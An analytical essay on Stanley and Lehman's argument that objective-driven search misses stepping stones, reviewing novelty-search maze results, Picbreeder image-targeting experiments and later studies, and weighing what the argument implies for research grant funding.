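# The stepping-stone argument against planning and funding research by objectives

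## Search, objectives and how research grants are awarded

The stepping-stone argument holds that when nobody yet knows how to reach an ambitious goal, the discoveries it depends on rarely look like the goal, so a search that keeps only what looks closer to the goal discards them. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman developed the argument at the University of Central Florida while working on evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by repeated selection and random variation. Much of their early evidence came from simulated robots in mazes. Their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* extended the argument to science funding and children's education, though the argument still uses the vocabulary of search algorithms.

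### Discovery as search

Stanley and Lehman describe discovery as a search through a space of possibilities. In an extract in FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a set of reading notes on their book, they imagine an enormous room that holds every possible image, nearly all of which look like television static. On this view, a painter who produces a masterpiece has found one of the few good images, and an inventor does the same in a room of machines. Nobody can see across the room, and the book also compares the search to crossing a misty lake from stone to stone without seeing the far shore. A stepping stone is any result that brings a further result within reach, whether or not the two resemble each other.

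An objective is a result that someone names in advance and then uses to judge attempts, keeping those that come closer to it and discarding the rest. In a computer search, the programmer writes an objective function, usually called a "fitness function" in evolutionary computing, which gives each candidate a numerical score for how close it is to the objective. For a robot that is supposed to walk, the obvious score is the distance it covers within the time limit.

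Scoring progress towards an objective can mislead a search. This problem is called deception, and it occurs when steps that raise the score lead away from the objective, or when steps towards the objective fail to raise the score. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. The objective is to free both fingers, and the natural measure of progress is how far apart they are. But pulling them apart doesn't work, and to get free you first have to push them together, which lowers the score. The walking robot has the same problem. A robot that swings its legs back and forth has found part of a gait, but at first it falls over, while a robot that throws itself forward lands further from the start. Selecting by distance keeps the second robot and discards the one that swings its legs.

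The finger trap contains one deceptive step. Stanley and Lehman call an objective "ambitious" only if it lies several unknown stepping stones away, and they expect deception to grow with the number of stones. Researchers in the field had known about deception since the 1980s and had remedies for it. Some remedies kept the population varied so that the search would not settle too early on one kind of candidate. Others led the population through a series of graded tasks. Lehman and Stanley reply that the misleading score still guides a varied population, and that graded tasks work only if the designer already knows which stepping stones to include.

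Their 2011 paper also gives a looser working definition, in which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable algorithm that follows the objective does not reach it in a reasonable time. It is then true by definition that objective-based search fails on deceptive problems, and the argument's force depends on how many problems are deceptive. The narrower definition, that the score leads the search away from the objective, is more useful because an experimenter can test it by checking the score along a route that works.

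### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, first published in 2008, is an algorithm called novelty search. It changes only how an evolutionary algorithm scores candidates. Candidates reproduce if they behave differently from earlier ones, regardless of how close they are to the objective.

In the maze experiments each candidate was a small neural network that steered a simulated robot. The program let the robot drive for a fixed time and then recorded its behaviour, which the experimenters had reduced to one fact: where the robot stood at the end. Next the program worked out how unusual that spot was. It compared the spot with the end points of the other robots in the current population of 250 and with a permanent store of earlier end points, picked out the 15 nearest, and averaged the distances. If x is the new robot, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours and "dist" is the difference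 in behaviour between two robots (here the squared straight-line distance between their end points), the novelty score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

with k = 15. A high value means that few robots have ended up nearby. The robots with the highest values became the parents of new ones, whose networks differed from theirs by small random changes. Any robot whose value passed a set threshold also went into the permanent store, which Lehman and Stanley call the archive. Its job in the algorithm is to stop the population from drifting back to places it has already been. In the wider argument the word covers any store of past results that later search can build on; for science that is roughly the published record.

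Suppose that dozens of robots have driven into the same dead end, close to the exit but on the wrong side of a wall. An objective function that measures distance to the exit ranks them all near the top, and their offspring keep hitting the same wall. Their novelty is close to zero, because each robot's 15 nearest neighbours are in almost the same place. A robot that turns round and stops in an empty corridor further from the exit scores badly on distance but well on novelty. If the corridor leads to the exit, only a search that selects for novelty will keep that robot.

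Lehman and Stanley explain why this differs from trying everything. Countless different networks bring a robot to the same spot, so there are far fewer behaviours than networks. The underlying method, NEAT, also starts with very small networks and adds to them gradually, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones. Once the population has tried all the ways of crashing into the first wall, a robot has to avoid that wall to end up anywhere new. The program checks whether each robot has reached the exit to determine when to stop, but the check does not affect which robots reproduce.

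### The maze results

Lehman and Stanley's 2011 paper compared novelty search with objective-based search on two mazes, both with dead ends that lead towards the exit. As a control, a third version of the program gave every robot a random score. Lehman and Stanley also repeated the experiment on the harder maze with two of its outer walls removed.

| Maze | Novelty search | Objective-based search | Random scores |
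|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

The hard-maze result is the one Stanley and Lehman repeat in the book, and the book's figures match the paper's. (A later passage in the paper gives objective-based search four successes instead of three, which looks like a slip and doesn't affect the comparison.) When novelty search succeeded, it needed about 35,000 trials on average, against a limit of 250,000. On the hard maze, selecting the robots that finished nearest the exit worked no better than selecting robots at random. On the medium maze, selecting for nearness to the exit did help. It took three times as many trials as novelty search but solved the maze every time, while random selection solved it only about half the time.

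Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to deceive a search that followed distance to the exit, so the result of 39 against 3 shows that such problems exist but not how common they are. In a version with missing walls, novelty search went from near-certain success to 5 successful runs in 100, and its difference from objective-based search was no longer statistically significant. A robot could now leave the maze and wander over empty ground, where every stopping place was new but none taught it anything about corridors. The walls had contributed to novelty search's earlier success by ensuring that a robot could reach new places only by learning to steer.

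Novelty search does not use the objective to choose parents, but the experimenters knew the objective when they decided which differences between robots would count. They recorded end positions because solving a maze means ending in the right place. The level of detail in the record mattered little. Novelty search still solved the hard maze when the program recorded only which quarter of the map a robot finished in, and also when it recorded 200 positions along the route. But when the program treated two robots as alike if they finished equally far from the exit, in any direction, the success rate fell to 11 runs in 40.

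The result also held with another algorithm and on another task. Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced the maze findings in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm, and found that searching for novelty alone reached a solution fastest, while combining novelty with the objective gave more exact solutions. In Lehman and Stanley's walking task, two-legged robots from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average over 50 runs, compared with 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance.

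Lehman and Stanley (2011) better addressed the worry about a hand-drawn maze in a book chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. Their program generated 360 mazes by repeatedly dividing an empty space with randomly placed walls, each with one gap. They measured difficulty by the length of the shortest route from start to exit, and took four mazes of each length from about 10 to 100 squares. Small evolved programs now steered the robots, with commands such as "turn left" and "if there is a wall ahead". They ran each method (novelty, objective, random) ten times on every maze.

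Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than either of the other methods, and it gained more from extra computing time. All three got worse as the mazes grew longer. Objective-based search began to fail sooner, but hardly any maze with a shortest route above 80 squares was reliably solved by any method. In the book, Stanley and Lehman write that the abilities of objective-based search "taper off much faster". This goes slightly beyond the chapter's statistics, because the test reported there compares the heights of the fitted lines, not their slopes. The experiment does show that deception was common enough in mazes not designed to be deceptive to give novelty search a clear lead, though it still could not reliably solve the hardest ones.

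### What Stanley and Lehman claim

Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives are useful in some cases. They think it makes sense to set and pursue a modest objective, about one stepping stone away. They also see a use for objectives at the end of a search. Novelty search does not tend to refine a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using an objective-based method to tune its most promising results. Nor do they ask individuals to give up their aims. In the extracts that FoAM reproduces, they say that a system can lack an overall objective even when each person in it has one, because those objectives differ. Their example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures from one another's work.

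Lehman and Stanley write that they "would be remiss" if a reader concluded that novelty search is "better" than objective-based search, and in the chapter they call it "no panacea". They expect it to struggle where the space of behaviours is too large or where behaviour is hard to define. One of their examples is sorting patterns into categories, because nothing in that task limits the possible behaviours as walls do in a maze.

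One common objection is that novelty is itself an objective. Lehman and Stanley answer that an objective describes a region of the space where the search should end, whereas novelty depends on what the search has already found and so changes with each new find. This answer holds for the sense of "objective" their argument needs, which is a result named in advance. But novelty search still uses a score, and scoring for difference can also go wrong, as it did when the walls were missing.

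Stanley and Lehman's most radical claim is that nothing reliably reaches a chosen distant target. Objective-based search fails because of deception, novelty search may go somewhere else, and a mixture of the two is also imperfect. They cite David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, by which no search method beats all others across every possible problem. The theorem is weak support because it covers vast numbers of problems with no structure at all, and the problems people care about may well have some. The random mazes are more relevant evidence, though they are only one kind of problem. Lehman and Stanley conclude that a search can either head for a specific target that is not too ambitious or turn up many interesting things that nobody chose beforehand. They present this trade-off as a possibility in the chapter and with more confidence in the book.

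The book also contains a stronger claim, that the greatest achievements become less likely when people make them objectives. The hard maze results support this when search by objective is compared with novelty search, but not when it is compared with search without any guidance. Search by objective succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and unguided search in 4 of 40, which is the same result for practical purposes. The advice is also difficult to apply, because it depends on whether an objective is modest or ambitious, and the number of missing stepping stones usually becomes clear only after somebody has crossed them.

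### How a project grant is awarded

In science the argument bears most directly on the project grant, which funds a particular piece of work whose purpose and content a researcher describes in advance. From 2026 the European Research Council (ERC) asks applicants to set out the scientific idea and its objectives in five pages, and the methods in a longer second part. Experts then score the proposal. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research, at least three reviewers write critiques and give preliminary scores, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The panel normally discusses the better-scoring half of its applications, then every member scores each of these from 1 (best) to 9 and the agency averages the scores. *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy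 and infectious diseases, gives the example of an average of 1.34, which is rounded to 1.3 and multiplied by ten to give a final score of 13. The score is a forecast of how likely the project is to have a powerful influence on its field.

Many funders then rank the proposals by their average scores and draw a funding line, a process described in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021). The budget generally determines where the line falls. Averaging favours proposals that no reviewer dislikes, and Stanley and Lehman also object to this reliance on consensus. Some funders are changing this procedure. About half of the institutes at NIH, the US agency, used to set a cut-off score. The agency abolished these cut-offs from January 2026 (NIH, 2025), and officials now weigh the scores together with priorities and budgets. In August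 2026 the agency proposed to stop releasing final scores and to report three broad categories instead. UKRI, Britain's main public funder, began changes in October 2026 that include trials of a first sift by its own staff. Under all of these arrangements, applicants must still describe a project and have that description judged before the work begins.

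## The Picbreeder experiment: the same images with and without a target

In the maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley set a goal and compared ways of reaching it. Brian Woolley and Stanley later took pictures that visitors to the Picbreeder website had already bred, with no common plan, and made them targets. They then ran the website's own algorithm to see whether it could find the pictures again, and it mostly failed. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, the slides of a talk, Stanley uses this failure to argue that "you can only find things by not looking for them."

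### How users bred the pictures

Picbreeder opened in 2008 and closed around 2016. A user who started from scratch saw 15 pictures, clicked on one or more they liked, and got 15 new pictures that varied or combined the chosen ones. After any number of rounds, the user could publish a picture to the site's gallery. Anyone else could then "branch" it by loading a copy and breeding new pictures from it, while the original stayed in the gallery.

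Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) explain in *Picbreeder* that people usually tire of breeding pictures after 10 to 20 generations, often before anything striking turns up. Branching solved this problem by letting users share the work. One landscape took 40 generations from a random start, and a user then needed only 14 more to turn it into a different landscape, because the shoreline and skyline were already there. By 2011 users had published over 7,000 pictures from more than 140,000 generations of breeding.

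Each picture comes from a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). The program gives the network each point's coordinates and distance from the centre, and the network returns the colour at that point. Its units compute simple functions that help produce regular shapes. For example, a bell curve can make the two sides of a picture match, and a sine wave makes a pattern repeat. NEAT, the algorithm that bred the maze robots, varies these networks and gradually enlarges them. Networks with random wiring almost always draw meaningless blobs.

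### The Skull and the car

One of the site's best-known pictures is a skull, which users reached after 74 generations. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) shows earlier pictures from its line of descent, which resemble a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) notes that left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36. A rough face with eyes and a mouth came before anything like a skull. Someone looking for a skull might well have kept the face, but would have had no reason to keep the dish.

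Stanley found a car on the site in a similar way. He wanted more alien faces, so he branched one that another user had bred. In some of the offspring, the eyes moved down the picture and turned into wheels. He lists a teapot, a penguin, a butterfly and a lamp with equally unlikely ancestors. These examples are all successes, so they don't show how many odd-looking pictures never led to a good one. But they do show that a good picture can descend from pictures that look nothing like it.

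### The six targets

Woolley and Stanley chose six grey pictures from the site, ranging from a simple blur to the Skull. For each one they ran NEAT 20 times, with Picbreeder's own code for varying the networks. A population of 150 replaced the user's 15 pictures, and each run could last 30,000 generations. A matching score replaced the user. It compared the candidate with the target on the grey value of every pixel and on the change between neighbouring pixels. If c and t are the values of one such feature in the candidate and the target, and n is the number of features, then

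d(c, t) = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

err = (1/n) · [d(c₁, t₁) + … + d(cₙ, tₙ)]

fitness = 1 − err²

A perfect copy scores 1, and a run counted as a success if it scored above 0.75. Woolley and Stanley say this threshold corresponds to an average error of 5.75%, but that figure fits the formula only if the squaring is left out. With the squaring, the threshold allows an error of about 14%. They also checked by eye that pictures scoring above 0.75 were reasonable copies.

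They also checked that the score could guide a search at all. They gave NEAT the correct wiring for the easiest target and let it adjust only the five connection weights. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, half of them within about 135 generations. The main experiment, in which the wiring also had to evolve, went much worse.

| Target | Runs solved, of 20 | Average generations when solved | Generations on Picbreeder | Functions and connections when solved | Functions and connections on Picbreeder |
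|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 19.5 and 23.4 | 6 and 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 20.3 and 26.4 | 7 and 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 18 and 24 | 10 and 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 9 and 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 25 and 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 23 and 57 |

A shortage of computing does not explain the failures. A run of 30,000 generations with 150 candidates examines 4.5 million pictures, while all of Picbreeder's users together, at 15 pictures a generation, had looked at about 2.1 million. The size of the original network does not explain which targets failed either, since the Warp's network is smaller than the Eye's and took a user only five generations to evolve.

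Where the runs succeeded, they produced larger networks than the originals, two to four times as large for the two easiest targets, according to Woolley and Stanley. They attribute this to the objective. A matching score rewards any small patch that makes the picture more like the target, and each patch needs its own bit of network, so the result is a "hodgepodge of functions". The growth could also have come from the length of the runs, since NEAT adds structure over the generations and these runs lasted hundreds or thousands of generations, against 1 and 12 for the originals. In the ten runs per target that the paper illustrates, the best networks were of similar size for every target, with 15 to 34 connections. For the Skull they had 22 to 29, at most about half the original's 57, so on the hardest pictures the targeted runs ended with less structure than the users' networks. Runs of the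 same length with random selection would have shown how much of the growth was due to having a target.

### Why a better matching score might do worse

The score could be criticised as crude, but Woolley and Stanley argue that a better one would have made things worse. Their example is the Eye, which a single user bred in 12 generations. Until about the seventh, the pictures look nothing like an eye. A more accurate measure of likeness would rank those early pictures even lower, so the search would discard them sooner. The one run that found the Eye again took 4,840 generations, and its intermediate pictures resemble the Eye. Woolley and Stanley conclude that likeness to the target is the wrong way to recognise a stepping stone.

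This is convincing about the user's route to the Eye, but a score only has to reward some route that works. The successful run followed a different route, on which likeness did rise, though slowly. Woolley and Stanley tried only one score, so their claim about better ones is untested. It also assumes that the search can move only as NEAT does, by random variation and selection.

### A named picture and any good picture

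A more serious objection is that Woolley and Stanley picked the Skull as a target after users had found it. Picbreeder users found some good pictures without anyone asking for a skull, whereas the targeted runs had to produce that particular skull, which is a very different task even for the same search method.

Suppose that there are 10,000 pictures people would think good, and that a run without a target has a probability of 0.0005 of finding any particular one, independently of the rest. It misses all of them with probability

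(1 − 0.0005)^10,000 ≈ 0.007

and so finds at least one about 99.3% of the time. If somebody names one of the 10,000 beforehand, the same run finds it 0.05% of the time. The success rate has fallen by a factor of about 2,000 and the search has not changed at all. (Real pictures descend from one another, so the finds are not independent. Clustering of that sort would lower the 99.3% and leave the 0.05% as it is.)

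On these numbers, 20 runs without a target would have about a 99% chance of all missing the Skull. A score of 0 out of 20 therefore cannot show that aiming at the Skull did any harm, or even that it was useless. If the matching score had raised the chance of success a hundredfold, to 5% per run, all 20 runs would still have failed more than a third of the time. The experiment had no control batch of untargeted runs judged by whether they hit the Skull, and such a batch would almost certainly have scored zero as well. The maze comparison does not have this flaw, because novelty search and objective-based search had to reach the same exit.

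Woolley and Stanley anticipated part of this. At the end of their discussion, they grant that somebody could dismiss the Skull because NEAT found it once and has shown no tendency to find it again. They reply that the "result" should be Picbreeder's steady supply of interesting pictures, and that nobody can dismiss the skull, the car, the dolphin, the penguin and all the rest together. They add that "once, after all, is enough for nature", since evolution has never produced the same organism twice in separate lineages.

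The reply is a good defence of Picbreeder as a source of pictures, but accepting it means giving up the comparison in the table, which judges the targeted runs by the standard the reply rejects. The reply also satisfies only someone who would be as happy with a teapot as with a skull. According to a footnote, people who come to Picbreeder with a particular picture in mind tend to find it frustrating, and breeding the Skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a human. So the untargeted method is no better than the targeted one at producing the Skull on request.

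The objection is weaker for the easy pictures. The Simple target came straight from a starting population, and NEAT could usually match it within a few hundred generations when its wiring was fixed. When the wiring could change, 6 of 20 runs had still not matched it after 30,000 generations. Rarity explains this poorly. The failed runs seem more likely to have added structure that brought small gains in likeness and then become stuck, as deception predicts, although searching over wiring and weights together is harder in any case.

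### The skull by gradient descent

Kumar and colleagues, including Stanley and Lehman, tried again to reproduce the Skull, this time with gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. It calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly at once. They converted the Skull's evolved network into a conventional layered one that computes the same picture, replaced its weights with random numbers, and trained it for 100,000 steps to reduce the average squared difference in colour across the pixels. The trained network drew a skull that looks identical to the original. The same procedure reproduced the Butterfly, which all 20 runs in 2011 had also failed to match, and an apple.

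So a search can reach the Skull by aiming directly at it, even with a measure of likeness no better than the one that failed before. Deception depends on the changes the search can make as well as on the score. A score that fails when a program makes random changes to a small network may work well when the program can adjust a thousand weights together. Gradient descent had some help, since the layered network was built around a known solution. It got stuck in all three attempts on the Skull's original sparse wiring.

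The copies differ internally from the originals. Each unit in a CPPN has a value at every point of the picture, so its contribution can be drawn as a picture. In the users' Skull, symmetry appears in the early layers, and the shape of the head, the eyes and the mouth have separate units. In the trained copy, the layers are a patchwork, and the two sides of the picture don't match until the last layer. When Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time, some weights in the users' Skull network opened the mouth or made an eye wink, and one weight in the users' apple network swung the stem. Varying a single weight in the trained networks mostly smeared the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this disorder "fractured entangled representation".

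This matters more to the stepping-stone argument than the failures of 2011. If a result is valuable for what others can build from it, two identical skulls can differ greatly in value. A user who branched the first would see other faces among the offspring, while branching the second would produce damaged skulls. But the evidence covers only three pictures and their nearest neighbours. A more direct test would be to keep breeding from both skulls and count what turned up.

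The cause of the difference is also unclear. Users evolved the Skull without a target, but they also chose every parent, and the algorithm grew the networks from almost nothing. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this growth may explain part of the result, though they suspect that the absence of a target matters more. They cite the oversized networks of 2011, which NEAT also grew, but with a target. This evidence is weak if those networks were large mainly because they grew for so long.

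### A model in place of the users

The 2011 experiment both added a target and removed the people, who can recognise when a blob is starting to look like a face. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) removed the people without setting a target picture. They rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text. In each session, the model was shown 100 pictures from the shared gallery, branched from one or started afresh, bred pictures for 20 generations and chose one to publish. Fresh copies of the model rated the gallery. Most runs used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each experimental setting had six runs of 2,000 sessions.

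The instructions still give the model a goal, which is to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". Thousands of different pictures would satisfy it, so the experiment compares a loose objective with the users' mixed motives.

To vary the users, Earle and colleagues had a model write up to 1,000 short personalities, such as a liking for the texture of feathers or the manner of a bored teenager, and gave each session one of them. They call these "agents", though the same model plays them all. To measure how varied a gallery was, they turned each picture into a point in a space where similar pictures lie close together, picked 100 points spread as far apart as possible, and recorded how large the spheres around those points had to be to cover the whole gallery between them. A larger radius means a more varied gallery. Visual coverage is the radius for the pictures, and semantic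 coverage is the radius for one-sentence captions of them. A third measure, semantic recall, is how close the gallery comes to depicting 1,824 common objects.

| Who chose the pictures | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Semantic recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| 10 agents | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.086 |
| 100 agents | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.089 |
| 1,000 agents | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |
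| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |
| Picbreeder's users | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |

A single agent made recognisable pictures, but its galleries were hardly more varied than those produced by random choice and contained dozens of near-copies of the same few forms. Using ten personalities did not help, because each kept returning to its own part of the gallery. One, looking for the red of terracotta, filled its part with plain red squares. With 1,000 personalities, an agent seldom found its own kind of picture on offer and had to start from another's. Visual coverage then rose about three-quarters of the way from the random level to the human one. This fits Stanley's view that a crowd with differing aims keeps a search broad.

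Semantic coverage with 1,000 agents exceeded the human figure, but the score overstates how varied the pictures were. Between 10% and 20% of the pictures in those runs were dense, noise-like patterns that hardly appeared under other settings. A captioning model can describe such a pattern in many ways, which spreads the captions out without adding anything a person would recognise.

The oddest failure came when the model could see its last ten steps. Several of these runs filled up with near-photographic soda-can lids seen from above, and visual coverage fell to 0.512, well below that of random choice. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the project page by Earle and colleagues (2026), shows a leaderboard for one such run that contains only can lids, each with the top rating of 5. The same model bred and rated the pictures, and top-rated pictures made up a fifth of the sample it saw when choosing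 what to branch. The search narrowed even though nobody had set a can lid as the target, because every choice reflected the same model's preferences.

Earle and colleagues also tested a skull that a model had bred. Changing its weights one at a time produced smooth variations that still looked like skulls, so it was less tangled than the gradient-descent copy. But no single weight opened the mouth or closed an eye, as some did in the users' version. This suggests that some of a network's internal order comes from growing it through selection, and that human choices may add more. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of having a target, because this skull and the gradient-descent copy came from different algorithms.

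### What is left of the 2011 claim

Woolley and Stanley overstate the case when they trace the failures to "the very practice of making the images objectives". The gradient-descent result is evidence against this, and so is a study that kept both the target and an evolutionary search. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) set user-bred pictures as targets for an algorithm that maintains a large collection of good but different candidates. Each new candidate competes only with others of its kind, so an unusual picture can survive even if others match the target better. This algorithm "far outperforms" ordinary objective-based search at matching the pictures. The 2011 failures therefore came largely from discarding whatever looked less like the target, which a search with a target doesn't have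 to do.

The remaining claim is about greedy searches, which make random changes and keep the closest match. In these searches, an image's likeness to the target is a poor guide to whether it leads there, and the poor results on the Simple target and the Eye suggest that this problem can arise within a dozen steps. There is better evidence now than in 2011 that pursuing a target gives a network a worse internal structure, even when the search succeeds, but the claim still needs an experiment that changes only the target. The same algorithm would have to breed networks with and without a target for equally long, and then someone would have to continue breeding from both sets.

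## The argument carried over to science, premise by premise

Nobody has run the maze experiment on a research agency. Stanley and Lehman extend their argument to science by analogy, mainly in the book's chapters on educational assessment and on innovation. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The prerequisites of major discoveries seldom resemble those discoveries.
2. Grant review and research planning select work by its visible contribution to a stated aim.
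3. So they reject many of the prerequisites.
4. Selection by many people's differing judgements of what is interesting keeps more of them.
5. So some funding, or most of it, should go to work without a stated aim.

"Some" leads to the weak conclusion that funders should reserve a share of their money for work without a stated aim, while "most" leads to the strong conclusion that ambitious objectives generally get in the way. FoAM's notes include passages that support both. On grants, Stanley and Lehman write that "some of our resources should support the interesting over the objective", and add that nobody is proposing to fund only what reviewers disagree about. That is the weak conclusion. The strong one appears at the start of the book, where they call objectives "obstacles towards more exciting achievements" and say the best way to achieve greatness is "to have no objective at all". Those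 lines are about achievement in general, and Stanley and Lehman ask for much less when they discuss research funding.

People who reject the strong conclusion can still accept the weak one. In *How to Nurture Scientific Discoveries Despite Their Unpredictable Nature*, the astrophysicist Abraham Loeb (2012) wants agencies to spend about 20% of their funds on open research in centres of excellence, with no set goals. He offers the figure only as an illustration. He credits goal-driven projects with important discoveries and wants them to remain the main business of funders. His proposal requires only that the last fifth of a budget would do more good without stated aims than with them, while the strong conclusion requires this of nearly the whole budget.

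### Resemblance, intention and planned detours

The book supports the claim about prerequisites with examples such as vacuum tubes before computers, engines before aeroplanes and radar equipment before microwave ovens. From these, Stanley and Lehman draw the "provocative hypothesis" that almost no prerequisite of a major invention "was invented with that invention in mind".

This hypothesis is about what inventors intended, but the argument depends on what a funder could have recognised. The inventors of the first engines did not intend them for aeroplanes, but anyone trying to fly in 1900 could see that they needed a light engine, and a funder who wanted flight would have had good reason to pay for one. Vacuum tubes are a better example of a stepping stone that a funder would have missed. The blogger kingcnut explains in *Review Essay* (2026) that they were first used to detect radio signals,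 which someone dreaming of a computer in 1900 had no obvious reason to care about.

The hypothesis about intention is also almost guaranteed to hold, because every invention depends on earlier work going back centuries, and at any time most people are working on something else. Computers depend on glassmaking and algebra, for example, but nobody developed either for computers. Only the last few decades before a discovery matter for funding, because that is when a funder who wanted the discovery could have paid for something useful.

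Unlike the maze robots, scientists can also plan a detour. Kingcnut mentions experiments in which an animal sees food behind a transparent fence and has to walk away from it to get around the fence. Chimpanzees and dogs usually manage this, but chickens find it harder. The chimpanzee still wants the food, and walks away from it because it has some idea of where the fence ends. A scientific theory can similarly show a researcher that a step would help even though it looks nothing like the goal. Reviewers can therefore ask whether a project would contribute to an aim, while the matching score in the Picbreeder experiment could measure only likeness to the target.

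That works only for what the theory predicts. Loeb gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists proposed in the 1960s and experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, eventually found through a programme designed to look for it. But in the early 1960s, by Loeb's account, a NASA panel turned down an X-ray telescope because the panel expected it to see little except stars like the Sun. When an X-ray satellite flew a decade later, it found many accreting black holes and other sources that the panel had not anticipated.

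Researchers can also split a goal into smaller ones. Kingcnut raises the moon landings as an obvious counterexample to the book, and replies that NASA could break much of the task into engineering problems. That was not possible in 1865, when Jules Verne suggested, not entirely seriously, firing people into space from a giant cannon. Stanley and Lehman object to graded tasks because the designer must already know the stepping stones. This is a good objection to a moon programme in 1865, but a poor one a century later.

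A programme can also follow several routes to one target. In *A Science Funding System Beyond the Linear Model*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2026) cites Operation Warp Speed, the US effort that spent more than $10 billion pursuing several Covid-19 vaccines at once. Warp Speed resembles the algorithm that Gaier and colleagues used to match pictures, which kept its target but also kept many different candidates. *The structure of invention*, a paper on how new technologies arise, says that some inventions come from "huge programmatic investment" and others from private work done with little money, and that attempts at a general account have failed because the cases vary so much. This casts some doubt on the strong conclusion, because it too is a general account.

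### What reviewers select

In the maze experiments, the program measured every robot's distance to the same exit, but grant applicants write their own objectives. An agency that funds a thousand projects has a thousand stated aims, most of them only a few years' work away, so, like Picbreeder, it may have no overall objective. An ordinary project grant is therefore quite unlike the search that failed in the maze. A programme to cure one disease is more like that search if reviewers judge every project by its contribution to the cure.

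Applicants to the same agency do share its criteria, and the book's better argument is about those criteria. Stanley and Lehman doubt that a moderately important result brings science any closer to a revolutionary one, and call importance "just another broken objective compass". A panel may accept any aim an applicant proposes and still rank the proposals by forecast impact, which then guides the selection as distance to the exit did in the maze. Planning can have a similar effect. Loeb complains that NASA asks applicants to list the milestones they expect to reach. He thinks only people who take no risks can meet that request.

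Many funders, however, already ask for unexpected work in their written instructions. Cooper and Licato (2022), in *Transformative research focus considered harmful*, collect examples from the United States. The National Science Foundation (NSF) requires reviewers to consider whether a proposal explores "creative, original, or potentially transformative concepts". A call from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, excluded work that would mainly produce "evolutionary improvements". Studies of review panels would be needed to show whether reviewers act on such instructions. Stanley and Lehman could also reply that calling a proposal "transformative" is another forecast of importance, and such forecasts seem to be poor. Cooper and Licato cite a survey of 72 highly cited ecologists, of whom only four had realised at the proposal stage that their work would be transformative. If the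 researchers didn't know, a panel reading their proposals would have had little chance of recognising it.

The next premise, that reviewers reject many prerequisites, is true, but it doesn't show that stated aims do harm. Suppose that an agency receives 1,000 proposals and can fund 200, and that 50 of the 1,000 would turn out to be stepping stones to something major. Choosing at random would fund 10 of the 50 on average and reject the other 40, so any funder with this budget that can't predict which proposals are stepping stones will reject most of them. To show harm, Stanley and Lehman need evidence that panels fund fewer than 10, and to recommend their alternative they need evidence that it funds more than panels do. The maze results don't settle whether panels would do worse than chance, since selecting by distance beat chance on one maze and not on the other.

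Science also keeps results that nobody needs yet. When an objective-based search algorithm discards a robot, later robots cannot build on it, but a person with a new problem can look up a journal article decades after it was published. This protects finished work, but it does nothing for experiments that were never funded and little for failed projects that nobody wrote up. An applicant whom one agency rejects can try another, so the danger of losing useful experiments is greatest when all the agencies use the same criteria.

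### Interest in place of aims

Stanley and Lehman want people to follow what they find interesting, because an informed person can judge more than whether something is new. The chapter summary *Why Greatness Can't be Planned* lists their practical suggestions for science. Funders should support some projects simply because they open new questions, fund people with a record of interesting discoveries without conditions, and set money aside for proposals that divide reviewers. They write in the book that "when experts radically disagree with each other, something interesting is happening." That is sometimes true, but reviewers can also disagree because one has noticed a fatal flaw that the other missed.

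Novelty alone won't work as a guide in science because experiments cost too much. An agency that makes 200 grants a year would need 175 years to match the roughly 35,000 trials that novelty search took on the hard maze. People choosing experiments have to be far more selective, so the case for the alternative depends entirely on their sense of what is interesting. The robots had no such sense, so their success isn't evidence that relying on it works.

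Picbreeder does provide some evidence, since its users chose what they liked. But they were looking at finished pictures, 15 at a time, and a bad choice wasted only a few seconds. A reviewer has to judge a description of work that nobody has done yet. Stanley and Lehman define interesting ideas as "those that open up new possibilities". That definition also depends on the future, so whatever makes importance hard to forecast may make interest hard to forecast too. They could answer that judging interest requires seeing only one step ahead. That would be an advantage, but the maze and picture experiments don't test it.

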